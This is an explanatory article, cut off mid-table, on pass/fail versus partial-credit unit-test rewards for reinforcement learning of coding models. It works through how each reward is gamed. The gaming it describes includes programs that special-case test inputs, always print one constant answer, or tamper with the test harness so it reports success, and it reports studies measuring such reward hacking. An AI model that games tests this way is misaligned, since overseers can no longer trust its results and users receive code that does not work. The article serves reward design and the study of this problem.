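# Pass/fail and partial-credit unit-test rewards for training coding models, and how each is gamed

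## How unit tests become a training reward

Coding models are large language models that write computer programs. Developers first train them on existing text and code, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, software scores them, and each update to the model makes high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward, and for code it usually comes from unit tests. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. The unit tests that score one problem make up its test suite.

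A test suite produces a list of passes and failures, which developers must reduce to one number per program for training. A pass/fail (or binary) reward goes only to programs that pass every test. A pass-rate (or partial-credit) reward equals the share of tests passed. The choice affects how well the model learns to program and which shortcuts earn reward without doing the intended task. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking or gaming.

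Tests took on this role because comparing a program's text with a reference solution worked badly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued that matching against one solution cannot account for the huge number of other programs that do the same job. In their data, wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity, than programs equivalent to the reference. They therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, and released HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

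### One training step

Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a typical setup. The training set holds 24,000 problems from programming contests. The model writes eight programs for each problem, which differ because its text is generated partly at random. The eight programs are called a rollout group. A full batch contains 1,024 programs, or 128 groups.

Each program then runs in its own sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the rest of the system. Chen and colleagues had built one for Codex because running unvetted, often faulty code is a security risk. Nous Research runs every program on all the tests for its problem, hundreds on average, with a limit of 15 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and −1 if it gives a wrong answer, times out or exceeds the memory limit on any of them. The training algorithm compares the eight rewards and adjusts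 the model.

Nobody reads the code in this loop. The algorithm receives one number per program, with no record of how the program got it.

### The rewards as formulas

Let a problem have K tests, and write s(1), s(2), … s(K) for a program's outcomes, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Then:

pass/fail reward = s(1) × s(2) × … × s(K)

pass-rate reward = (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(K)) / K

A single zero makes the product zero, so a program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0 under the first formula and 0.9 under the second. Both formulas give 1 if and only if every test passes, and they differ only for programs that pass some tests and fail others.

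A staged reward also gives credit for steps that come before any correct answer. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used an early version: +1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program's reward reaches 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything, and the last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The paper's rationale is that the reward should target crashes and missing output if they account for many failures. But a program that prints one arbitrary word gets 0.6 without solving anything. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a method for training several cooperating models, gives its code-writing model less credit for the early steps: 0.10 for building, 0.10 for running, and 0.80 times the share of tests passed.

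### From reward to update

The standard training algorithm for this kind of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on each problem. GRPO drops that model and uses the average of the rollout group instead:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a program more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (a word or word fragment) in a program gets the same advantage, so a well-written loop in a below-average program also becomes less likely. If one program in a group of eight passes under a pass/fail reward, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Scoring failures as −1, as Nous Research does, gives the same advantages as scoring them 0, because subtracting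 the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the difference.

The effect of a program's reward therefore depends on how it compares with the rest of its group. A reward of 0.4 makes a program more likely in a group that averages 0.2 and less likely in one that averages 0.6. Some researchers use a variant called RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the mean of the others in the group and skips the division.

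If all eight programs earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this a silent group in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that, for pass/fail rewards, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. For eight programs, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and zero when none or all pass.

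If each program has a chance p of passing, a group of eight will all pass or all fail, and so give no training signal, with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is 66% for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 92% for one it solves 1% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the measured success rates of a small open model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. The formula also applies to code, but the percentages depend on the model and the problems.

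On hard problems, a pass/fail reward is zero for nearly every attempt, so many groups produce no update. Partial credit can reduce this sparsity problem because eight failing programs usually pass different numbers of tests, which gives them different rewards and therefore non-zero advantages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *VeRPO* that partial success carries more information than complete failure and deserves some reward, but they warn that a plain pass rate encourages the model to collect reward from easy tests.

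But partial credit can only help on hard problems. When all eight programs pass, they all earn 1 under either formula, so the group provides no training signal. Nous Research found that its starting model already solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 problems on every attempt, and suggested removing them before training.

*DAPO* (2025) proposed another remedy, dynamic sampling, which leaves the pass/fail reward unchanged. The trainer generates extra groups, discards those where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and continues until the batch is full. This takes more computation, and a problem that the model never solves still contributes nothing.

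### What a score can hide

A denser reward produces more updates. Whether they are good updates depends on what the partly successful programs are, and three kinds need separating.

A near-miss is a genuine attempt that uses a sound method but fails at least one test, such as a sorting routine that works on every list except an empty one. A pass/fail reward gives it zero, the same as a blank file. A near-miss's pass rate depends on how many of the tested outputs the bug affects. It could be close to 1, or it could be 0 if even a small bug makes every output wrong.

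Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected answers for particular test inputs without solving the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports one example, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

Harness tampering means interfering with the software that runs the tests so that it reports success whatever the program does. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways to game rewards in software repositories. Better tests can expose special-casing, where a program has memorised the old tests, but they don't help when the program controls the report. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which the developers of the Qwen models describe how they build rewards for coding agents, therefore tracks overfitting to visible tests and harness tampering separately.

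A program can pass some tests honestly and still be far from correct. A brute-force solution that tries every possibility may pass the small tests but run out of time on the large ones, and no minor fix will make it fast enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, group such programs with test-overfitted ones as shortcuts that a pass-rate reward can reinforce. That grouping makes sense for judging whether the model is learning good methods, but it is less helpful for measuring gaming, since a slow program is usually just a weak attempt.

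### Why passing is only a proxy

Wang and colleagues define functional correctness as producing the expected output for all valid inputs. No finite test suite can check that for most problems, and small suites fall well short. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) measured the shortfall by expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold and rescoring existing models. Every model's score dropped, by up to 19.3% on pass@1 and up to 28.9% on pass@100.

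Those scores use the field's usual measure of skill. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs for a problem, counting the c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n all fail. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, so the two ends of the scale measure rather different things: how reliable a typical attempt is, and whether a solution lies within the model's reach at all. A program that fails one test counts for nothing in either.

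Researchers had already disagreed about partial credit when evaluating models. The paper introducing APPS, an earlier set of programming problems, reported the percentage of tests passed as well as the percentage of problems solved. According to Chen and colleagues, it did so only because solve rates were too low to measure reliably, and they chose not to use the partial-credit measure themselves.

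*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes false positives, where a wrong program passes the tests, from false negatives, where a correct one fails. During training, a false positive reinforces a mistake and a false negative penalizes correct work. Many false positives occur because the suite never checks some case. Others come from gaming, where the model exploits a leak or a weakness. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built the open coding model DeepCoder, found flawed and missing tests in several popular datasets and kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This filter removes suites that reject the official solution, but it doesn't check whether the remaining suites reject wrong programs.

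Hiding tests from the model gives some protection against gaming. The model can read visible tests while it works, such as the sample cases in a contest problem, but only the grader has access to hidden tests. Training tasks built from software repositories usually use hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* describes these tasks as giving the model an old version of a project and a description of a bug, then computing the reward by running hidden tests on the repaired code. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides these tests into fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and should pass after it, and pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and must still pass.

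Hiding a test from the model makes special-casing harder, because a special-cased program has to contain the expected answer. But if the hidden test sets the reward, each training update still favours any program that passes it, whether or not the program is correct. An independent check requires separate tests that were not used to compute the reward.

Zhao and colleagues built such a check for finished agents. SpecBench has 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite that exercises features one at a time and a hidden suite that combines them. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and the hidden tests use queries that combine several of these operations. Every frontier agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. SpecBench measures gaming by the gap between the two pass rates, and the 90th percentile of that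 gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad because an agent that builds each feature in good faith but fails to connect them also produces a gap.

### Two questions for the evidence

Comparing pass/fail and partial-credit rewards means asking which one trains the better programmer and which one the model games more. Pass@k on new problems, with tests the model cannot exploit, measures programming ability. Measuring gaming requires reading the programs, watching how the model produced them, or comparing its scores on visible and hidden tests. The kind of gaming matters as well as the amount, since a reward might produce less gaming overall but more of a worse kind.

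A model can pass fewer test suites even as it solves more tasks without cheating. *The Verification Horizon* reports "clean" and "hacked" solve rates separately across three benchmarks of repository repair. After the Qwen Team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, the hacked rate fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and the clean rate rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the total fell from about 69% to 61%, and anyone counting only passed suites would have concluded that the model got worse.

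## What each reward pays for honest and dishonest programs

Part of the comparison doesn't require training a model. Given a group of programs and their test results, the two formulas are enough to calculate which programs each reward would make more likely.

For example, a contest problem might be to decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given target. The suite has 20 tests, and the correct answer is NO for 13 of them and YES for the other 7. Two of the tests, one with each answer, also appear in the problem statement as samples. The model writes four programs, and none passes every test.

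- The slow program uses the right method: it goes through the list once and checks whether each number's partner has already appeared. But it stores the earlier numbers in a Python list instead of a set, which makes every check slow. It passes the 8 tests with small inputs and times out on the other 12.
- The always-NO program prints NO without reading its input, and passes 13.
- The special-cased program recognises the two samples, returns their answers and prints nothing for any other input. It passes 2.
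- The crashing program passes none.

| Program | Tests passed | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | +0.44 |
| Always-NO | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | +1.42 |
| Special-cased | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.73 |
| Crashing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.12 |

Under pass/fail, the group gives no training signal. Under the pass rate, the group mean is 0.2875 and the standard deviation is about 0.256, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training makes the slow program more likely, which is desirable because replacing one data structure would fix it. But the push toward printing NO is more than three times as strong. Models do find this kind of answer. *Agnostics*, a 2025 paper on training models in less common programming languages, reports that when wrong programs earned a small reward for running without error, the model wrote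 programs that only printed a fixed string such as "0".

The special-cased program does badly here only because of the three programs it is compared with. If those three had all crashed, the rewards would be 0.10, 0, 0 and 0, and dividing by the small standard deviation would give the special-cased program an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct program would get among three crashes.

### A program that tampers with the tests

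Now replace the crashing program with one that tampers with the harness, so that the harness reports 20 passes out of 20.

| Program | Pass/fail advantage | Pass-rate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Always-NO | −0.58 | +0.34 |
| Special-cased | −0.58 | −1.32 |
| Tampering | +1.73 | +1.40 |

Tampering scores highest under both rewards. Its lead over the next-best program is 2.31 under pass/fail and 1.06 under the pass rate. The smaller lead is not reassuring, since it exists because partial credit also gives the always-NO program a positive advantage.

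A correct program would also score 20 out of 20, so neither reward can distinguish it from the program in the last row. The table therefore also describes a group in which the model has solved the problem once, and even there the pass rate reinforces printing NO and discourages the slow program. If a second correct program replaced the special-cased one, the advantage of always printing NO would drop to −0.44. Partial credit stops reinforcing that answer only once correct programs are common enough to raise the group mean above 0.65.

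### Incentives under pass/fail

For pass/fail rewards, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the advantages as a function of the share p of programs that pass:

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p / (1 − p))

Rarer successes get larger advantages. One pass in four gets +1.73, and one pass in sixteen gets +3.87. A lone pass in a group of G programs gets √(G − 1), the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. Under the pass rate, a lone full pass reaches that maximum only if all the other programs have the same pass rate.

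This matters most on problems that the model cannot solve. Honest attempts at such a problem, including near-misses, all fail, so a group made up only of them gives no training signal. Only programs that pass the whole suite without solving the problem can create a signal, and the first of them gets the strongest possible reinforcement. The same can happen on an easy problem if a test has the wrong expected answer, since no honest program can pass that test.

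Once an exploit has spread, the formula also heavily penalizes honest programs that fall short. If three programs in a group of four tamper and the fourth is an honest near-miss, each tampering program gets only +0.58, while the honest one gets −1.73.

Mroueh also derived the policy that GRPO would reach if every update ran to its optimum, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. (A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the programs it might write.) In that solution, training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so the mix of passing programs stays as it was at the start. If a model initially solves a problem honestly once in a thousand attempts and tampers successfully three times in a thousand, three-quarters of its passing programs will involve tampering, however high its pass rate climbs. Real training uses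 small groups and stops short of the optimum, so the mix also depends on chance. Whichever kind of passing program appears first is reinforced first, which gives it an early advantage.

Partial credit gives some protection against tampering when a problem is too hard to solve honestly. Suppose that honest attempts pass 40% of the tests on average and never all of them, while attempts to tamper succeed one time in ten and otherwise crash. Under pass/fail, the average reward is 0.10 for tampering and 0 for honest work. Under the pass rate, tampering still averages 0.10, but honest work averages 0.40. This protection lasts only while tampering is unreliable, and each successful attempt makes that way of tampering more likely.

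### Incentives under partial credit

A pass-rate reward makes each test in a suite of 20 worth 0.05, whether it checks an empty list or the largest input the problem allows. A model can therefore raise its reward gradually by either fixing bugs or hard-coding answers. For example, hard-coding the sample whose answer is YES into the always-NO program raises its reward from 0.65 to 0.70. Under pass/fail, a program that hard-codes 19 of the 20 answers gets no reward, so a model can't learn to special-case in small steps and has to cover the entire suite in one attempt.

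Harness tampering doesn't earn reward in steps like this, since one successful change usually makes every test report a pass. Partial credit therefore encourages easy, incomplete tricks, while pass/fail leaves complete exploits as the only way to earn reward on hard problems.

How much partial credit misleads depends on the mix of easy and hard tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this mix in *Beyond Binary*, a revised version of the VeRPO paper, using the open model Qwen3-8B on TACO, a large collection of contest problems. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. Before training, more than 90% of the tests were easy on 53% of the problems, and the skew toward easy tests grew during training.

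Wang and colleagues argue that this produces a "cardinality bias". Each test adds to the group's average reward in proportion to the share of programs that pass it, so easy tests account for most of the average because there are so many of them. A program then beats the average mainly by passing more easy tests than the others.

A test that every program passes adds the same amount to each reward and to the mean, so it cancels out of every advantage. The reward is distorted by tests that most programs pass and some fail. For example, a program might switch to a faster method and pass the one test with a very large input, but break two easy tests. Its score falls, although it may now be much closer to a full solution.

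Duplicated tests have a similar effect. Suppose the two-number problem gets 20 more tests with small inputs, half of them with the answer NO. The slow program passes all 20 and rises to 28 out of 40, or 0.70. The always-NO program passes ten and drops to 23 out of 40, or 0.575. The ranking reverses even though neither program has changed. Pass/fail doesn't have this weakness, because repeating a test cannot change whether a program passes every test.

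Grouping cases would also help. If each test contained many yes/no questions and a program had to answer all of them correctly to pass, always printing NO would rarely earn any reward.

Real test suites can misrank programs in this way. Li and colleagues describe a brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests before running out of time and outscored a flawed program that was closer to the reference solution. They found similar reversals in over a third of the groups that contained both kinds of program.

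### When the best policy changes

A defender of partial credit could reply that this concerns only unfinished programs. A full pass still scores higher than anything else, so a model that keeps improving should eventually pass every test under either reward.

The two rewards agree on the best policy when the model can reliably write a correct program. Doing so earns an average reward of 1 under both, which is the maximum. Reliable tampering also earns 1 under both. The rewards disagree when the model can't pass every test, either honestly or by tampering. Under pass/fail, every policy then earns 0, so none is better than another. Under the pass rate, the best available policy for the two-number problem is to print NO, or to print NO and hard-code the other sample.

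Most training problems fall somewhere in between, and on these the pass-rate reward can favor printing NO even when the model sometimes solves the problem. Suppose the model solves the problem with probability p, and its failures resemble the slow program and score 0.40. Honest attempts then average p + 0.40 × (1 − p). Printing NO always scores 0.65, which is higher if p is below about 0.42. A model that could solve the problem on four attempts out of ten would therefore score higher on average by always printing NO. Under pass/fail, honest attempts have the higher average whenever p is above zero.

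### The theorem on reward shaping

Reward shaping means giving a learner extra reward for intermediate progress, and researchers have known since the 1990s that it can go wrong. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

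Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such failures. Give every state of the task a number Φ, its potential. In the bicycle task, Φ could be higher the closer the bicycle is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must then equal

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ equal to 1, riding in a full circle earns nothing, because the gains on the way toward the goal cancel the losses on the way back.

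The theorem states that with shaping of this form, a policy is best under the shaped reward exactly when it is best under the original one. For the proof, let Q(s, a) be the most reward the learner can expect after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it does not change their ranking. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other form of extra reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

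The ending needs special care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode that stops after N steps. All the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The learner's actions affect which state an episode ends in, but not which state it starts in. Grześ gives an example with two exits, where one gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the learner prefers the exit that gives no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this.

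A pass-rate reward does not meet this condition. Here, pass/fail is the original reward, and the shaping is whatever the pass rate adds to it. For a model that writes one program and stops, the finished program is the final state. The pass rate adds 0.40 for the slow program, 0.65 for the one that prints NO, and nothing for a program that passes every test. Shaping that satisfied the theorem would have to add the same amount in all three cases.

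Setting the potential to zero at the end doesn't fix this either. The last step would then cancel all the partial credit, so the slow program would gain 0.40 and lose 0.40. Every failing program would again have a total reward of zero, and an all-fail group would provide no training signal. In algorithms that assign credit step by step, shaping of the form the theorem covers can still be useful because it moves reward to earlier steps. That doesn't help in standard GRPO, where every token in a program gets the same advantage. For single programs trained this way, a trainer can't have both the theorem's guarantee and a signal from all-fail groups.

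So the theorem does not support the claim that dense rewards are harmless. It doesn't show that they always do harm either, because its converse allows for further assumptions that make them harmless, such as the reliable full solution described above. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes bonuses that a learner can collect repeatedly, which encourage it to prolong the task, from one-time bonuses, which avoid this but can still change which outcomes the learner prefers. A pass rate on a single submitted program is a one-time bonus, so it doesn't encourage the model to prolong the task, but it can still lead the model to prefer a wrong program.

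### A small weight on partial credit

A natural way to keep partial credit from outweighing a chance of full success is to add only a small amount of it to the pass/fail reward. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work on long computing tasks. It adds 0.25 times a progress score between 0 and 1, so a pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues deliberately keep the score at the final state. They acknowledge that this gives up the theorem's guarantee and calculate what remains of it. If the best policy can pass every time, it is still the best under the combined reward. For policies that sometimes fail, the combined reward can favour the less successful of two only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

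On the two-number problem, with the pass rate as the progress score, a program that always prints NO earns 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.16. An honest attempt earns an average of 1.25p + 0.10 × (1 − p), which is higher once p exceeds about 5%. When the pass rate alone was the reward, that threshold was 42%. In a group with one correct program and the slow, always-NO and special-cased ones, the always-NO program's advantage is now −0.44 instead of +0.34.

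In a group without a pass, though, the small weight has no effect under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling, so multiplying all four rewards in the first table by 0.25, or by 0.001, leaves every advantage unchanged. Printing NO still gets an advantage of +1.42. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) traced a training collapse to this effect in agents that received a bonus for accurate predictions and rarely completed their tasks. The agents settled into situations that were easy to predict. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation made the same bonus harmless, while skipping the all-fail groups only partly fixed the problem.

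Hu and colleagues accept that the progress score is the whole objective in such groups, and they try to make it hard to game. Before admitting a task to the training set, they check that 14 known gaming strategies all score zero on it. Credit for each stage also depends on the stages before it, so a correct summary built on a wrong table earns nothing. The code that measures progress is separate from the code that determines whether the agent has passed. An agent that fooled only the pass/fail check would earn 1, while an honest solution would earn 1.25, so this design can sometimes distinguish tampering from success. With an ordinary pass rate, printing NO scores 0.65, and a tampering program corrupts the same harness that counts the passes.

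When a model revises its code over several drafts, a trainer can reward the change from one draft to the next, which is closer to the theorem's form. *COBALT* (2026) adds to the reward a tenth of the difference between a new program's pass rate and that of the best earlier draft, so a model cannot gain from this term by breaking a program and then repairing it. But if all the programs in a group follow the same earlier drafts, COBALT subtracts the same pass rate from each. That pass rate cancels when the algorithm compares the programs, which leaves ordinary partial credit at a tenth of the weight.

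COBALT's main reward also gives 0.2 to a program that passes at least half the tests but not all. On a yes/no problem with one question per test, at least one of the two constant answers, YES or NO, passes half the tests or more. The always-NO program would get the 0.2, while the slow program, which passes 8 of 20 tests, would get nothing from that part of the reward.

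## What published training recipes chose, and why

Published training recipes for coding models usually use a pass/fail reward. Wang and colleagues argue for partial credit but describe binary test results as the normal reward for GRPO and its variants. *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models to revise their own contest solutions, also departs from pass/fail but calls it the standard reward in this field.

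A published recipe is good evidence of what a team did and believed, but much weaker evidence of how the same model would have turned out under another reward, because few teams train a model both ways. The French company Mistral did so with its reasoning model Magistral.

### DeepCoder

The best-known argument for pass/fail comes from DeepCoder-14B, which Together AI and the Berkeley-based Agentica project released in April 2025. They spent two and a half weeks training a 14-billion-parameter open model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, on contest problems.

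Luo and colleagues first tried existing problem collections, but KodCode and LeetCode were too easy for their model, and others had flawed or missing tests that often produced null or misleading rewards and destabilised training. They settled on about 24,000 problems. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, 16,000 came from SYNTHETIC-1, 7,500 from a verified version of TACO, and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent contests. Every problem had at least five tests and an official solution that passed them all.

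A program earns 1 if it passes every sampled test and 0 if it fails any of them. A badly formatted answer also earns 0. For problems with many tests, the team used only the 15 hardest, judging difficulty by the length of a test's input. *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the time limit as 6 to 12 seconds.

This design was meant to prevent gaming. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says that the reward and the cleaned data together should keep the model from printing memorised answers to public tests, or from handling simple edge cases without solving the core problem. Bansal (2025), in *DeepCoder-14B*, explains the choice by saying that partial credit "could lead to 'reward hacking'". Both describe a precaution, and neither mentions a training run in which partial credit had gone wrong.

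### Which part of the design prevents which trick

The choice of tests also helps prevent special-casing, though these accounts credit the all-or-nothing rule. In the earlier two-number problem, 12 of the 20 tests have large inputs. DeepCoder's rule would keep those 12 and the three longest of the small ones. The two public samples would probably be among the five dropped, because samples are usually short enough to read. The special-cased program, which handles only the samples, would then pass none of the 15 remaining tests and earn nothing under either reward.

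Removing the samples is less effective against a program that always prints NO. At least nine of the remaining 15 tests have the answer NO, so a pass-rate reward would give that program 0.60 or more. The slow program, which uses the right method, would drop to 3 out of 15, or 0.20. An all-or-nothing reward would give the always-NO program zero, because at least three of the remaining tests have the answer YES.

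The argument against partial credit is stronger when models earn reward from easy cases than when they memorise the answers to public tests, because a team could prevent the memorising by leaving public tests out of the reward and keeping the pass rate. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) uses a similar set-up for models that revise their code over several attempts. After each failed attempt, the model sees one failing public test, but the reward it is supposed to maximise is the pass rate on hidden tests.

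Selecting tests by length is also most likely to remove those with an empty list or a list with one number, because their inputs are very short. A program that handles every large input but crashes on a one-number list could then pass all 15 tests and earn the full reward.

The five-test minimum is also a weakness. If a yes/no problem has five tests, each with one question and an even chance of either answer, a program that always prints NO has a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all. With 15 tests, the chance is 1 in 32,768. Pass/fail rewards discourage shortcuts only when the test suite is large or varied enough to make them fail.

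### Whether the DeepCoder team tested its choice

Agentica's model card covers the data, the changes to GRPO and the benchmark scores, but reports no comparison between pass/fail and partial credit. Neither does the README for rLLM, Agentica's training library. The README links to public logs of "all training runs and ablations" (an ablation is a run that changes one part of a recipe to see its effect), and those could include a comparison.

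The published scores can't stand in for one. DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one attempt each, up from 53.0% for its starting model. But the team changed much more than the reward:

- They removed two standard terms from the training objective, one that encourages varied output and one that penalises drift from the starting model.
- They stopped penalising answers that ran into the length limit.
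- They allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens.
- They filtered some of the problems by difficulty before training.
- They raised the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens partway through.

The cap on answer length alone makes a large difference to the result. When Agentica capped answers at 16,000 tokens, DeepCoder scored 45.6%, below the 50.2% of its starting model. Agentica attributes this to the trained model writing longer answers, which the cap often cuts off. DeepCoder outscored its starting model at 32,000 tokens, and its lead grew at 64,000.

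The difficulty filter is more directly related to the reward, because problems that are far too hard or too easy give no training signal under pass/fail. Agentica judged DAPO's dynamic sampling too slow, so it filtered problems before training. This takes less compute, but the selection doesn't adjust as the model improves.

Together AI again used a pass/fail reward for DeepSWE, an agent that repairs software repositories, but this time its stated reason was "to keep things simple".

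### The same problems with every test

NousCoder-14B uses DeepCoder's problems and adapts grading code from DeepCoder's library, but runs every test instead of a sample of 15. A program that crashes on a one-number list would fail if any test covers that case.

Nous Research's brief explanation for its choice of reward is that each problem has a verifiably correct answer, so the outcome can be scored. The explanation doesn't mention gaming. The team compared training algorithms, using the same reward for each. DAPO reached 67.87% on LiveCodeBench, and two variants of another algorithm reached 66.26% and 66.52%.

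Pass/fail rewards can take less compute than pass-rate rewards, because one failed test settles the reward and the rest can be skipped. Nous Research describes running the three to five longest tests first and stopping if the program fails any of them. A pass-rate reward needs a result from every test, which can use a lot of compute on plainly wrong programs when each problem has hundreds of tests.

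Nous Research's plans also include an alternative to partial credit, which is to run the model's code on the public tests, show the model any errors or wrong answers, and let it try again before the final pass/fail reward. The model could then read how its program failed, so the reward would not have to convey that information.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had a much broader training set that included code. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real GitHub issues. A contest program has to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed, and a bug fix has to pass all the unit tests. For mathematics, the paper gives a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. It gives no values for code, though pass/fail is the natural reading.

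DeepSeek-AI did more than Luo and colleagues to check some of its tests. Before reinforcement learning, it collected 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder to prepare a set of example solutions. The original tests were not public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions time out. DeepSeek-AI used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

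DeepCoder's filter, which checks only that the official solution passes, has no equivalent of that last step.

### Recipes that reward partial success

Early test-based rewards for language models scored a failing program by how it failed, not by how many tests it passed. PPOCoder, the method in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a staged scale from +1 for passing every test down to −1 for code that does not compile. Other methods of the period had similar scales. Under PPOCoder's scale, a program that runs but gives wrong answers gets −0.3 whether it fails one test out of 20 or all 20. Such a reward can teach a weak model to write code that runs. Once all the model's programs run, the reward gives no further guidance until one of them passes every test.

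*SecureCodeRL* has similar early steps but adds the pass rate on top, so the program that always prints NO gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 0.86, compared with 0.65 from the pass rate alone. When every program in a group runs and prints something, the 0.6 and the factor of 0.4 cancel out of GRPO's advantages, so the reward has exactly the same effect as a plain pass rate. The early steps matter only when some programs in the group crash or print nothing.

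Other recipes use the pass rate, the share of tests a program passes, directly as the reward. They include PRIME, a 2025 method that also estimates a reward for each token; CURE, a 2025 method that trains one model to write both programs and unit tests; and X-Coder, a 2026 model trained on synthetic contest problems.

*RefineRL* gives partial credit in a way that depends on the order of the tests. It counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total and squares the result:

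reward = (tests passed before the first failure / number of tests)²

The squaring is meant to give less reward for easy early tests and more for later ones. A program that fails halfway through the tests gets 0.25, and one that fails nine-tenths of the way through gets 0.81.

Stopping the count at the first failure may matter more than the squaring. Suppose the two-number suite runs the NO sample first, then the YES sample, the other small tests, and finally the large ones. The slow program passes the first eight tests and gets 0.16. The special-cased program gets 0.01. The always-NO program fails the second test and gets 0.0025, even though it would pass 13 tests in all and rank first under a plain pass rate.

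That result depends on the order of the tests, so a team using this reward has to check their order as well as their content. If the suite opened with nine tests whose answer is NO, the always-NO program would get about 0.20. If it opened with a large input, the slow program would get nothing.

*RefineRL* compares its reward with pass/fail and with an unsquared version of the same reward. The unsquared version also stops counting at the first failure, so the comparison does not include the ordinary pass rate.

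### The recipes side by side

The table gives each team's reason and any comparison with another reward, where known. A dash means unknown.

| Recipe | Year | Reward | Stated reason | Compared with another reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCoder | 2023 | +1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing, −1 for not compiling | — | — |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Program must pass all tests | — | — |
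| PRIME | 2025 | Pass rate | — | — |
| DeepCoder | 2025 | 1 for passing all sampled tests (at most 15), otherwise 0 | Prevent memorised public answers and settling for easy cases | None in the model card or README |
| CURE | 2025 | Pass rate | — | — |
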